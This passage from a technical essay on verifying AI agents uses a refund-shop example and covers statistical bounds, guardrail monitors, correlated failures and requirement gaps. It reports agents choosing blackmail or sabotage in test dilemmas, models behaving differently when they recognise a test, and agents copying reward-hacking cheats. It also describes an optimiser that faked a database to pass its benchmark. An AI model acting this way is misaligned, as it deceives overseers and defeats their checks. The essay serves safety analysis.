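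Wadhwa and colleagues also extended BEAVER from single prompts to a distribution. They paired ordinary requests with system prompts written to provoke violations, and drew the pairs uniformly. For every model, at least 42% of the prompts in the e-mail task were risky, with 95% confidence. The calculation counts undecided prompts as not risky, so it gives a lower limit on the share of risky prompts, but showing that a model meets a requirement takes an upper limit.

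*Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents a programming language that lets users choose and describe a distribution of prompts. Lumos draws independent prompts from that distribution and calculates confidence limits. In one test, the researchers showed models 200 simulated driving scenes for each combination of question and weather. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL answered correctly in 78% to 88% of cases in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain, with 95% confidence.

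A change in the environment can invalidate an accuracy estimate. The network's measured accuracy was 83.2% in scenes without rain and 6.0% in rainy scenes. A test in which 5% of the scenes are rainy would give an overall accuracy of about 79%, but in a town where half the scenes are rainy, the same network would be right only about 45% of the time.

Like other accuracy scores, these figures don't separate harmless errors from dangerous ones. The correct answer to the question about the turn was always yes, so every error was a needless refusal to turn, which may do no harm. In another scene, a model called Llava described the road as clear when there was a barrier ahead.

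The settings used to generate text also affect the measured result. Chaudhary and colleagues combined Lumos with BEAVER to measure how often Qwen3-4B keeps e-mail addresses private under adversarial prompts. Over all the replies the model could generate, the average lower and upper bounds were 52% and 76%. When they sampled one reply per prompt with the default settings, the result was 94% to 99%.

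An updated model is a different network, so the old trials are no longer evidence about the one in use. When the provider releases a new version, the shop can keep its bound p − r but has to repeat its 15,000 trials. If the provider changes the model without telling its customers, the shop won't know that its evidence no longer applies.

Narrow, structured outputs seem easier to certify than prose. *Conformal risk control* is a statistical method for keeping a system's expected error below a target. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026), 47 of the 51 certificates that one variant produced at strict targets were for JSON, a structured data format. Other tasks, including question answering, almost never received one. This is mildly encouraging for derived requirements, which often concern an amount or an order number.

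### Monitors that can be wrong

The shop's refund check enforces the requirement exactly, so the shop needs no evidence about the model. But many monitors are themselves learned components, so somebody has to establish how much they miss. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson method to put an upper limit on the share of attacks that a language-model guardrail misses. The limit assumes that the test attacks are independent draws from the attacks the guardrail will face, but real attackers look for attacks it misses.

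A monitor that judges each message separately can also miss conversations that become unsafe although every message in them is acceptable, as *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes. Lin, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Trajectory-Level Safety Risks in Black-Box Multi-Turn Interactions*, therefore built a monitor that follows the whole conversation and forecasts failures. It predicted 88.3% of them, 2.4 turns ahead on average, with a false alarm rate of 12.3%.

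Such a monitor can reduce what engineers need to show about the model. If every correct alarm prevented the failure, only 11.7% of the model's failures would become system failures. A limit of 2 in 10,000 on the system would then become about 17 in 10,000 on the model, and confirming that takes about 1,750 failure-free conversations instead of 15,000. However, the monitor would interrupt roughly one in eight of the shop's harmless conversations. The calculation also assumes that the monitor catches this model's failures as often as it caught those in the study.

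To ensure that an alarm leads to a safe action, Zheng and colleagues recommend an arrangement called Simplex. A monitor switches control from the learned component to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. The proof then concerns the simpler controller, which is small enough to analyse, but the monitor has to switch early enough for that controller to recover.

### Training a model on its requirement

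Developers can train a network towards a precise requirement. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehaviour, and found a method that improved scores for all ten. However, a better benchmark score may not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used a test made of fictional dilemmas in which an AI agent can reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or other unethical means. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. Misbehaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the training examples also included the assistant's reasons for behaving well. Training on cases like the test did not, however, reduce misbehaviour in separate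 automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

A data set less similar to the test, in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice, worked better. With 3 million tokens of it, the model did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas, and did better in an audit. In Li, Wichers and colleagues' *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), two models with identical final training adopted different values because they had earlier been trained on different descriptions of how they should behave. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

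Suppose the shop trains its model on thousands of letters, each with a refund within the customer's balance. The examples fit the rule "stay below p − r" and the rule "stay below the number that follows the word *balance*" equally well. The two rules agree until a customer writes "my balance is $90" in a letter about a $40 claim. A test on letters like the training examples would not reveal which rule the model had learned.

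Narrow generalisation matters less here than for a model's character, because the shop needs good behaviour only at its own refund desk. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training sensible for some narrow problems. But the derived requirement applies to every trace, including those unlike any in the training data. The shop should therefore test the model on letters kept out of training, including kinds that the training data lack. It might also train the model on the reason for the limit, which is that total refunds must not exceed the price. A model that had learned the reason might adjust when the program starts adding postage, although Kutasov and colleagues tested ethical dilemmas, not arithmetic.

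### When the component can recognise a test

All the sampling arithmetic assumes that the network behaves the same way in tests as in use. If it can distinguish the two, its violation rate may differ between them, and 15,000 failure-free trials limit only the rate in tests. The trials then support the requirement only for conditions that the network cannot distinguish from a test.

A network can produce misleading test results without intending to deceive. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs do in fiction. A shop that tests its agent as "Claude" and deploys it as "Rosie" could get misleading results for the same reason.

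Models can also recognise that they are being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's work on this in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved more often when researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition. A model may also recognise a published test because its training data included a description of it. For their 2026 experiments, Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial training predated publication of the blackmail scenario.

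Testers can look for such remarks in a model's written reasoning, but this is becoming less reliable. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model may detect a test without mentioning it. Its final answer can also differ from its written reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues examined two reasoning models that drafted code before giving their final answer. When the draft was secure, the final answer had more than a 10% chance of being insecure in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for the other.

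A proof that covers every input avoids this problem, because it holds regardless of which inputs the network classifies as tests. BEAVER only partly avoids it. It covers rare replies that sampling would miss, but people still choose the prompts.

The shop can also gather evidence from real use. If it picks refunds to audit at random after paying them, the model's decisions can't depend on which ones will be audited. A clean audit of 15,000 independent refunds would support the limit for the period they came from. However, the evidence arrives only after the shop has taken the risk, and it doesn't cover a cue that has yet to appear, such as an unusually large balance. The method also needs a record of the correct answers, which the shop has in its payment records but a car usually lacks.

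Other evidence comes from inside the model. Lindsey's team is working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity for misbehaviour that doesn't show in its text. Suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested, as in the Sonnet 4.5 work, may make it behave in tests more as it does in use. But the altered model differs slightly from the one customers get, and researchers can't be sure they have found every internal signal of that recognition. They also have to estimate the miss rate of any detector of internal signals on examples they already know about.

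A complete account of how a network works could in principle show whether it behaves differently in tests than in use. Producing such an account was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team, but Lindsey says the team now concentrates on more immediate safety work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

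## What happens when several learned components are combined?

The perception contracts and refund limits above treat one component as unknown and everything else as fixed. If a shop uses one language model to pay refunds and another to keep the accounts, it has two unknowns, and whether each behaves well may depend on the other. The basic assume-guarantee rule doesn't cover this case, because it needs one component that meets its condition regardless of what it runs alongside.

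### When each guarantee rests on the other

Call the two models the payer and the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper reports the balance, the payer pays a refund and reports the amount, and the cycle repeats. Their contracts are:

- *Bookkeeper:* if every amount the payer has reported so far is right, the next balance is right.
- *Payer:* if every balance the bookkeeper has reported so far is right, the next refund is within the balance and the payer reports it correctly.

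Each contract assumes what the other guarantees, but the argument isn't circular, because it proceeds by induction over time. Before the first balance, the payer has reported nothing, so the bookkeeper's assumption holds and the first balance is right. The first refund is therefore within the balance and correctly reported, which makes the second balance right, and so on for as long as both agents meet their contracts. If something does go wrong, the agent that made the earliest mistake must have broken its own contract, because everything the other agent did before then was right.

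Abadi and Lamport give this argument for two processes that each keep a variable at 0 as long as the other does. In *Conjoining Specifications*, they point out that a plain "if E, then M" is too weak for this argument, because it lets a system break its guarantee M first, provided that the environment breaks the assumption E later. The payer could then overpay on Monday and still fulfil its contract because the bookkeeper misreported the balance on Tuesday. They therefore require M to stay true at least one step longer than E.

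The induction fails for liveness. Suppose the payer's contract is to eventually answer a complaint if the bookkeeper does, and the bookkeeper's contract is to eventually answer if the payer does. If each waits for the other to answer first, neither ever answers, but both fulfil their contracts because neither assumption becomes true. There is no earliest mistake to find, because an answer could still follow any period of silence.

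One remedy is to put times into the contracts, as *Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (2022) does for computer networks. "The bookkeeper answers by minute 5" is a safety property, since a violation shows at minute 5. If the payer must answer by minute 6 whenever the bookkeeper has answered by minute 5, each promise depends only on an earlier one. The first promise can't depend on another, so one agent must promise to answer without waiting. Logicians have also found rules for circular arguments about liveness, and *Symbolic construction of GR(1) contracts for synchronous systems with full information* (2015) credits one to Kenneth McMillan. However, Namjoshi and Trefler (2000) showed that sound circular rules can be incomplete, typically for liveness properties, which means the combined system may have a property that the rule can't prove.

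### Two refund agents and one balance

Two sessions that handle the same purchase at the same time can both pass the refund check before either pays, and giving each agent its own contract doesn't prevent this. Suppose two support agents must each keep a refund within the balance p − r. Both read a balance of $100, and then each pays $60. The shop has now refunded $120 on a $100 payment, although each refund was within the balance its agent had read.

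The bound p − r was derived from code with a single agent, where nothing changes r between the check and the payment. With two agents, "r stays the same until I pay" becomes an assumption about the other agent, or a rely-condition in Jones's terms. A breaks B's assumption by paying first, which A's contract does not forbid. The induction cannot start because neither agent's guarantee implies the other's assumption.

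The backward calculation gives the right answer if it covers both payments. When both agents check before either pays, the condition is r + a + b ≤ p, or a + b ≤ 100 here. Neither agent knows the other's amount, so the shop has to divide the requirement or change the code:

- It can give each agent a fixed share of the balance, such as $50. This is safe but blocks a single valid refund of $60. A division into $70 and $30 is just as safe, so there is no least restrictive pair of requirements.
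- It can make each agent hold a lock from its check until its payment, which is the kind of condition that the 2002 algorithm computed for the Writer.
- It can have the scaffold check and pay in one indivisible step. B's refund then fails because only $40 remains, and the shop needs no guarantee from either model.

A monitor also has to cover both agents. Two sessions that each pay $60 could both pass the kind of session-level check that Xiao and colleagues use, unless the sessions share a running total.

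### Contracts that hold with a probability

Engineers can rarely prove that a language model always keeps its guarantee. A *probabilistic contract* therefore adds a number: if the environment satisfies the assumption, the component satisfies the guarantee with probability p. Bensalem and colleagues show how to combine such contracts, using a care-home robot whose plans come from a language model. Three layers of checks have to succeed:

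- The *user layer* checks the plan against the caregiver's instructions and the home's policies. It succeeds 95% of the time.
- The *operational layer* checks that the robot is in conditions for which it has been certified. It succeeds 90% of the time.
- The *functional layer* controls movement and prevents collisions. It succeeds 92% of the time.

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be the failure rates of the three layers, with illustrative values of 5%, 10% and 8%. The paper gives four ways to calculate the probability that all three layers succeed, and each needs different information.

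| Information | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each layer's failure rate | 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) | at least 77% |
| Also how often each pair fails together (2% for every pair) | 77% + 3 × 2% | "at least" 83% |
| Also how often all three fail together (0.4%) | 83% − 0.4% | exactly 82.6% |
| Each layer's success rate when the earlier layers succeed | 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 | exactly 85.7% |

The first calculation assumes the worst case, in which no two failures ever coincide.

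The second result can't be a lower bound, because it is higher than the exact value below it. Adding the pairwise overlaps corrects for double counting in the sum, but overcorrects when all three layers fail together. All three can't fail together more often than the pair that least often does, so subtracting 2% gives a valid lower bound of 81%.

The last two results are both meant to be the exact value of the same probability, but they differ because their inputs conflict. If the operational layer succeeds in 94% of the cases where the user layer does, both succeed in 0.95 × 0.94 = 89.3% of cases. The two layers must then fail together 4.3% of the time, not 2%. With the 2% figure, the factors become 0.95, 0.916 and 0.949, and their product is 82.6%.

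The fourth calculation uses the *chain rule* of probability. It doesn't require the layers to be independent, because engineers measure each layer only on the cases that the earlier layers handled correctly. An error in one factor changes the result by almost the same amount. For example, if the middle factor were 0.90 instead of 0.94, the probability would fall by 3.6 percentage points.

Bensalem and colleagues add that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another. In their example, the operational layer drops to 75%, and the lower bound stays below 77% even if both other layers improve to 99%. If the operational layer dropped only to 85%, the same improvements would raise the bound to 83%. In general, only a weaker claim holds, that the system can't be safer than its weakest layer.

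### Does every agent need three separately certified layers?

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that an agent can't be deployed safely without these three layers, each certified separately, because the information needed for each check becomes available at a different time. The robot's makers can compare a plan with the caregiver's instructions before the robot observes anything. Only sensor data can show that Room 15 is closed for a clinical procedure. Whether the robot's arm hits someone depends on movements that haven't happened yet. They therefore argue that any design with fewer stages either puts a check at the wrong time or rebuilds the three stages inside one component.

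The point about timing is sound, and the backward calculation also leads to it. The refund requirement mentions the policy service's reply, so no program can check it before the reply arrives. But the conclusion goes further than the argument supports. A single program that makes three checks in sequence counts as three hidden layers, so the proof shows at most that an agent needs checks at three different times. Bensalem and colleagues reply that hidden boundaries stop anyone from measuring the chain rule's factors separately. That matters to engineers who want to combine those measurements, but not to those who test whole runs.

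The refund desk is a counterexample to the claim about agents in general, because the scaffold's one check before each payment is enough there. The paper requires authorisation before the agent observes anything. The scaffold's check comes after the run has begun, but this does no harm because no money moves before it. The proof also assumes some chance of failure in physical movement, and a refund desk has no arm or wheels for a functional layer to control. The number of checks needed depends on the safety property and on when the values in it become known.

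Bensalem and colleagues restrict their three-layer framework to single agents. They say that extending it to several agents would require a fourth layer that traces each incoming instruction back to a verified person.

### Two copies of one model

The simplest way to combine success rates is to multiply them, which assumes that failures are independent. Varun Bhardwaj took this approach earlier in 2026 in the first paper on *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, a framework with two kinds of rule. An agent breaches its contract as soon as it breaks a hard rule, but it may break a soft rule if it recovers within a set number of steps. In 1,980 sessions with seven models, agents complied with the hard rules 88% to 100% of the time. The framework also detected 5.2 to 6.8 soft violations per session, which agents without contracts had no means of detecting.

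When two agents run in sequence, the framework requires the first agent's output to meet the second's precondition, as in ordinary assume-guarantee reasoning. It then multiplies the two agents' success rates by the probability of a correct handoff. The product is valid only if, given a correct handoff, the second agent's success doesn't depend on the first's. The first paper stated this condition but didn't test it.

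In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) gave pairs of agents 18,000 tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit. Conventional code checked whether each agent had kept its hard rules. The first agent was always mistral-small-24b. The second was another copy of that model, a smaller model from the same vendor, or a model from a different vendor. Each pairing received 6,000 tasks.

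| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both fail | Both fail if independent | Share of missions with any failure in which both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37.2% | 36.3% | 14.6% | 90.0% |
| Same vendor (ministral-8b) | 50.8% | 38.2% | 19.9% | 73.6% |
| Different vendor (gemma-3-12b-it) | 36.9% | 33.1% | 14.0% | 79.5% |

Changing the model reduced the dependence between the two agents' failures, but changing the vendor as well had no clear further effect. The odds ratio, which compares the second agent's odds of failing when the first fails with its odds when the first succeeds, was about 780 for two copies, 130 for the same vendor and 110 for different vendors. The difference between the two vendor conditions is within the margin of error. The last column makes a different vendor look worse than the same one because the smaller model failed alone on 757 missions, compared with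 225 for the other vendor's model. These extra failures make the overlap proportionally smaller but don't distort the odds ratio.

Some of the dependence could come from the handoff, since a bad output from one agent makes the next agent's work harder. But in smaller experiments where the agents never saw each other's output, two copies of the same model still failed together more than different models did. Some missions may also be hard for every model, which would explain the large overlap in failures even between vendors. The experiment also can't fully separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a weaker one.

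The main experiment used fairly small models that failed more than a third of the time. In another 1,901 missions, the stronger grok-4.5 went first and failed only 33 times. The second agent also failed in all 33 of those missions, whereas it would have failed in about two if the failures had been independent.

### When shared failures help and when they hurt

Bhardwaj and colleagues warn that multiplying success rates gives operators false reassurance. Bensalem and colleagues say that when layers share a model, assuming independence makes the estimate too pessimistic. Both can be right, because the effect depends on how the components work together. Take two components that each fail 10% of the time:

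| How failures coincide | Both work | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 0% |
| Independently | 81% | 1% |
| In 90% of the cases where either fails | 89.5% | 9.5% |
| Always | 90% | 10% |

If both components must work, as in a chain of handoffs, the system succeeds more often when their failures tend to coincide. If one backs up the other, the system fails only when both fail, so with the 90% overlap it fails almost ten times as often as multiplying their failure rates predicts.

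The main experiment was a chain in which both agents had to succeed. Multiplying their individual success rates gives a predicted mission success rate of 38.1%, but two copies of the same agent achieved 59.7%, so assuming independence gave a conservative estimate here. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that this holds for any two positively dependent components that must both work. Their warning about assuming independence applies to backups, such as one agent reviewing another's work. Bensalem and colleagues mistakenly write in an appendix that the system's risk rises as layers fail together more often. They define the system as safe only if every layer succeeds, so if each layer's failure rate stays fixed, more joint failures generally lower the risk.

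The requirement derived for each component depends heavily on whether the components fail independently. Suppose the system may fail in 2 of 10,000 cases, and a harmful refund goes through only if one agent proposes it and a reviewing agent misses it. If the two agents fail independently at equal rates, each may fail in 141 of 10,000 cases, because 0.0141² ≈ 0.0002. If their rates are equal but they fail together in 90% of the cases where either fails, each may fail in only 2.1 of 10,000. Adding the reviewer therefore relaxes the requirement on the proposer by a factor of about 70 when failures are independent, but by only about 5% when they overlap this much.

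### A certificate that doesn't assume independence

Adding the components' failure rates gives an upper bound on the probability that at least one fails, even if the failures aren't independent, but this bound is often useless. If four agents each succeed 75% of the time, their failure rates add up to 100%, so the guaranteed minimum probability that all four succeed is zero.

Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on this by measuring how often groups of agents succeed together. Four agents have 16 possible combinations of success and failure. An optimiser finds the lowest probability that all four succeed, under any assignment of probabilities to these combinations that fits the measurements within a margin for sampling error. For four copies of one model on 717 missions, this lower limit was 24.6% when the measurements covered single agents and pairs, and 41.2% when they also covered groups of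 three.

All four agents actually succeeded in 53.3% of the missions. Counting those successes directly supports a lower limit of about 50%, which is better than either calculated limit. Engineers who can run the whole system should therefore count whole runs, as Bhardwaj and colleagues also recommend. The calculation is for systems that nobody has yet run end to end, though it still requires running smaller groups of agents on the same missions.

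Fitting a standard statistical model of the dependence is riskier. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed two three-agent cases with identical individual and pairwise success rates, but the probability that all three agents succeed is 39.2% in the first and 33.0% in the second. The fitted model assumes the first case. When the second was true, the model's supposed 95% lower limit was valid in 36% of simulations with 250 missions but in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

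The calculated limit still assumes that missions are independent of each other. A second certificate avoids this assumption by treating the evidence as a series of bets. To show that a system succeeds more than 80% of the time, a tester might start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.125 after every success and halve it after every failure. If the true rate is 80%, the average multiplier is 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, so the score does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. The tester can check the score after every mission and stop as soon as it reaches 20, which would invalidate an ordinary test. The missions may depend on each other, as long as the chance of success on the next one never exceeds 80% when the claim is false.

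### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that checking agents separately can fail even when nothing is random. The paper represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules, where each rule says which capabilities together produce another. The example has three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and f, and one rule:

u₁ and u₂ together produce f

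The system must never acquire f, and the rule for reaching f requires both u₁ and u₂. An agent with only one of them can't reach f, so an agent with u₁ and an agent with u₂ each pass a separate check, but together they can reach it. Suppose one agent can read customers' card numbers and another can post on the shop's public page. Together they can publish the card numbers, which neither could do alone. By the theorem, combining two safe sets of capabilities can give an unsafe one. This couldn't happen if every rule had a single prerequisite, because whenever the two agents could reach f together, one of them could already reach it alone.

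Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of this effect and presents the formal treatment for AI agents as the contribution. Of 900 recorded runs with several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed several capabilities at once. Such steps are therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often they lead to harm.

The theorem is an argument against certifying parts separately, but not against deriving their requirements from the whole system. Another theorem in the same paper gives a check that works, which pools the agents' capabilities, applies the rules until nothing new appears, and tests whether f is among the results. The check is fast because its running time grows roughly in proportion to the size of the rule list. Working backwards from f gives the joint requirement that the agents must not have both u₁ and u₂ between them. If one agent already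 has u₂, the other must not have u₁.

Assume-guarantee reasoning would also have caught the problem. The first agent is safe only if no partner supplies u₂, and the second agent violates that assumption. Spera objects that assume-guarantee methods verify a fixed system, whereas companies keep adding agents and tools. The shop would indeed have to repeat the derivation after each addition. Both the derivation and Spera's check would miss the danger if nobody had put the rule into the model.

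The protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other have a similar weakness. *AgentRFC* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) identifies security properties that hold for individual protocols but fail when the protocols share infrastructure.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents can also change each other's behaviour. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test, which only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed this test, or report the fault. In most experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

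Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a record in which a teammate's cheat was labelled as accepted, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Guarantees based on testing agents alone can fail when one agent reads another's work. Suppose two agents solve the same problem, the second after reading the first's accepted submission, and harm follows only if both cheat. If each cheats 4% of the time when tested alone, multiplying the rates gives a 0.16% probability that both cheat. But if the second agent cheats 94% of the time after the first has cheated, the probability is 0.04 × 0.94 ≈ 3.8%, over 20 times higher. The 4% rate holds for the second agent only if the first agent's submission contains no cheating.

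Catching the cheats offered limited protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked better when nobody had accepted the cheat. After one warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied an accepted one. Agents could also carry the habit over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

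The surrounding system has some control over this, because the scaffold decides what each agent reads. It could withhold rejected submissions instead of labelling them, which would have hidden all but one of the 172 cheats. Vaid didn't test this. Withholding them might also reduce cheating itself, since agents cheated more after seeing honest teammates fail. With six failing teammates in view, 14% of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

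The results come from programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's resistance in one setting may not carry over to another. A shop that wants to rely on an agent's measured failure rate should therefore show the agent other agents' mistakes, both accepted and rejected, when measuring it.

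## Which unacceptable behaviour can a derived requirement miss?

Suppose the shop correctly derives the requirement amount ≤ p − r and proves that its language model always meets it. The model can still propose a refund of −$50, which the payment program treats as a charge to the customer. The requirement allows this because the shop's property, r ≤ p, sets only an upper limit on r, and a charge lowers r.

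Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out a way to locate such faults in the 1990s. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates three descriptions:

- The *requirement* R is a condition that the customer wants to be true of the world.
- The *domain assumptions* E describe how the world behaves whatever the new software does.
- The *specification* S is a condition on the events that the software and the world share.

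The specification is adequate if the requirement follows from it and the domain assumptions:

E, S ⊢ R

For a learned component, R is the system-level property, S is the derived requirement, and E is the assumed environment, which includes the surrounding code as well as the physical and social world. A faultless derivation shows that R follows from E and S, and a faultless discharge shows that the component meets S. Neither shows that E is true or that R is what people want. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the written requirements and what people want the *requirement gap*, and the difference between the assumed environment and the real one the *model gap*. It argues that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either gap is closed.

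### Harms that the property leaves out

To rule out the negative refund, the shop needs a condition that compares r before and after the payment and requires that r never fall. Together with r ≤ p, this gives 0 ≤ amount ≤ p − r. Adding only a lower limit, 0 ≤ r ≤ p, is not enough. Suppose the customer has paid $100 and already received $60. Substituting r + amount for r gives −60 ≤ amount ≤ 40, so the model may still take back the $60.

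| System property | Derived requirement when p = 100 and r = 60 | Harm it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| r ≤ p | amount ≤ 40 | charging the customer any sum |
| 0 ≤ r ≤ p | −60 ≤ amount ≤ 40 | taking back the earlier refund |
| 0 ≤ r ≤ p, and r never falls | 0 ≤ amount ≤ 40 | paying nothing on a valid claim |

The calculation gives no warning of an omission. If N is a condition that the shop forgot, then

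wp(program, S and N) ⊆ wp(program, S)

so leaving N out only enlarges the set of acceptable outputs and makes the requirement easier to prove. Contradictions, by contrast, do come to light. Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, gives the example of automated train doors, which must not open unless the train is standing at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. When a burning train stops between stations, no command satisfies both rules. The set of acceptable outputs is then empty, and the engineers have to decide which rule gives way.

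Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, uses a chemical plant to show that a correct component can still allow unacceptable behaviour. The plant reliably makes its chemicals while releasing toxic material into its surroundings. "Failure" has meaning only relative to a requirement, and the plant meets its production requirements, so by that standard it has not failed. A shop whose model never overpays could similarly meet its requirement while mistreating its customers.

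People leave conditions out partly because they don't know them yet. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a manager who recognises the need for human approval only after an agent has processed its first four-figure refund. Other conditions seem too obvious to write down. In one case, an AI optimiser had to speed up a key-value store, a simple kind of database. Its version raised throughput about sixfold and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the data and instead regenerated the benchmark's predictable values on request. Nobody had written that a store must keep what its clients give it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit that they hadn't thought to either.

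A derived requirement can also miss unacceptable behaviour because the meaning of a word is unclear. Jackson warns that a convenient noun may not refer to anything definite, and asks whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. Similarly, the shop has to decide whether a voucher is a refund. If r includes only money, an agent that can also issue vouchers could refund the full $100 and add a $100 voucher without violating the requirement.

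Some harms are visible only by comparing runs. Suppose the model refunds $40 for a broken kettle when the customer writes fluent English and $25 otherwise. Every refund is within the balance. Equal treatment, like noninterference, is a condition on pairs of runs, so no requirement on single runs can express it.

A derived requirement makes omissions easier to find, because it states exactly what the model may do. A reviewer can find the refund of −$50, for example, by trying the extreme values that the requirement permits. Krentsel and colleagues recommend that reviewers look for implementations that satisfy the written requirements but defeat their purpose. They add that more reviewers help little if they all work from the same incomplete documents.

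### What a customer comes to believe

Suppose a customer with a valid $40 claim asks the shop's agent whether it is worth pursuing. The model replies that claims like this rarely succeed, and the customer gives up. The agent never calls the refund tool, r stays at zero, and the trace satisfies every condition in the table. The reply passed through the interface, but the harm came from its effect on the customer's thinking, which is outside the interface.

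The guarantees for verified scaffolds depend on effect exclusivity, and a change of belief is an effect that no typed action records. Requirements can, in principle, cover events beyond the interface. Jackson explains that software controls distant events through chains of cause and effect. For example, a lift's software switches a motor, and the motor raises the car. This works only if E describes each link, which in a lift means the motor, the cable and the shaft. For the customer, E would have to describe what a particular person concludes from a particular sentence and then does as a result.

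Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe the same obstacle for the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the listener's life, so the rule needs a very detailed model of the world. They consider instead forbidding advice that the chatbot believes is harmful. This rule needs no model of the listener, but verifying it requires reliably reading a network's beliefs, which is difficult.

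A ban on false statements would not be enough either. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) cites research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading information on social media had 50 times the impact of false information. A model could accurately summarise news stories for someone who then adds the misleading context. The statement that few claims succeed might also be true of the shop's claims overall but still mislead a customer with a sound claim.

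### When the assumptions about the world are false

The shop's real aim is that customers never get back more than they paid. Reducing this to r ≤ p relies on the domain assumption that money returns to customers only through the refund tool. But cardholders can also dispute a payment with their bank. If a customer gets $60 from the agent and then recovers the full $100 from the bank, they have received $160 in total. The model has still met its requirement, and the program has kept r below p because r is only 60.

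Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, show where such assumptions enter. Their example is a zoo turnstile, whose software must ensure that entries never exceed the number of coins paid. The software receives a signal for each coin and for each push on the barrier, but none for an entry, so its specification can't mention entries. They derive one that it can meet:

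1. In this mechanism, pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push. There are therefore never more entries than pushes.
2. It is enough to keep the number of pushes at or below the number of coins.
3. The software can prevent a push by locking the barrier.
4. At least 760 milliseconds pass between one push and the next, so after a push that uses up the last coin, the software has that long to lock the barrier.

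If two children squeeze through on one push, entries exceed coins even though the software meets its specification. The fault is in the first step, which is a claim about the turnstile and its visitors, so a proof about the software can't detect it.

Krentsel and colleagues argue more generally that a more detailed model of the environment is still a model, and reasoning inside it can't show that nothing important lies outside. They allow an exception where people deliberately limit what they care about. An 8-bit adder has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, and if the only requirement is that it output the right sum modulo 256, both gaps can be closed for certain. Heat, timing and power consumption would each need a new requirement and new assumptions. The property "the variable r never exceeds p" is limited in this way, unlike "no customer gets back more than they paid".

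Installing a component can make the assumptions false. Jackson therefore wants E to describe the environment as it will be once the system is running, but notes that changes in traffic patterns and human habits are very hard to predict. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, people start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars as they get used to them, so a safety record from the first million miles may no longer apply.

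The same can happen to a derived error rate. Suppose the shop tolerates $1,000 a month in refunds on false claims. It receives 20 false claims a month, each for $100, so the model may approve at most half of them. Customers then find out which letters work, and the number of false claims rises to 100. If the model still approves half, it costs the shop $5,000 a month. To stay within the $1,000 limit, it could approve only 10%.

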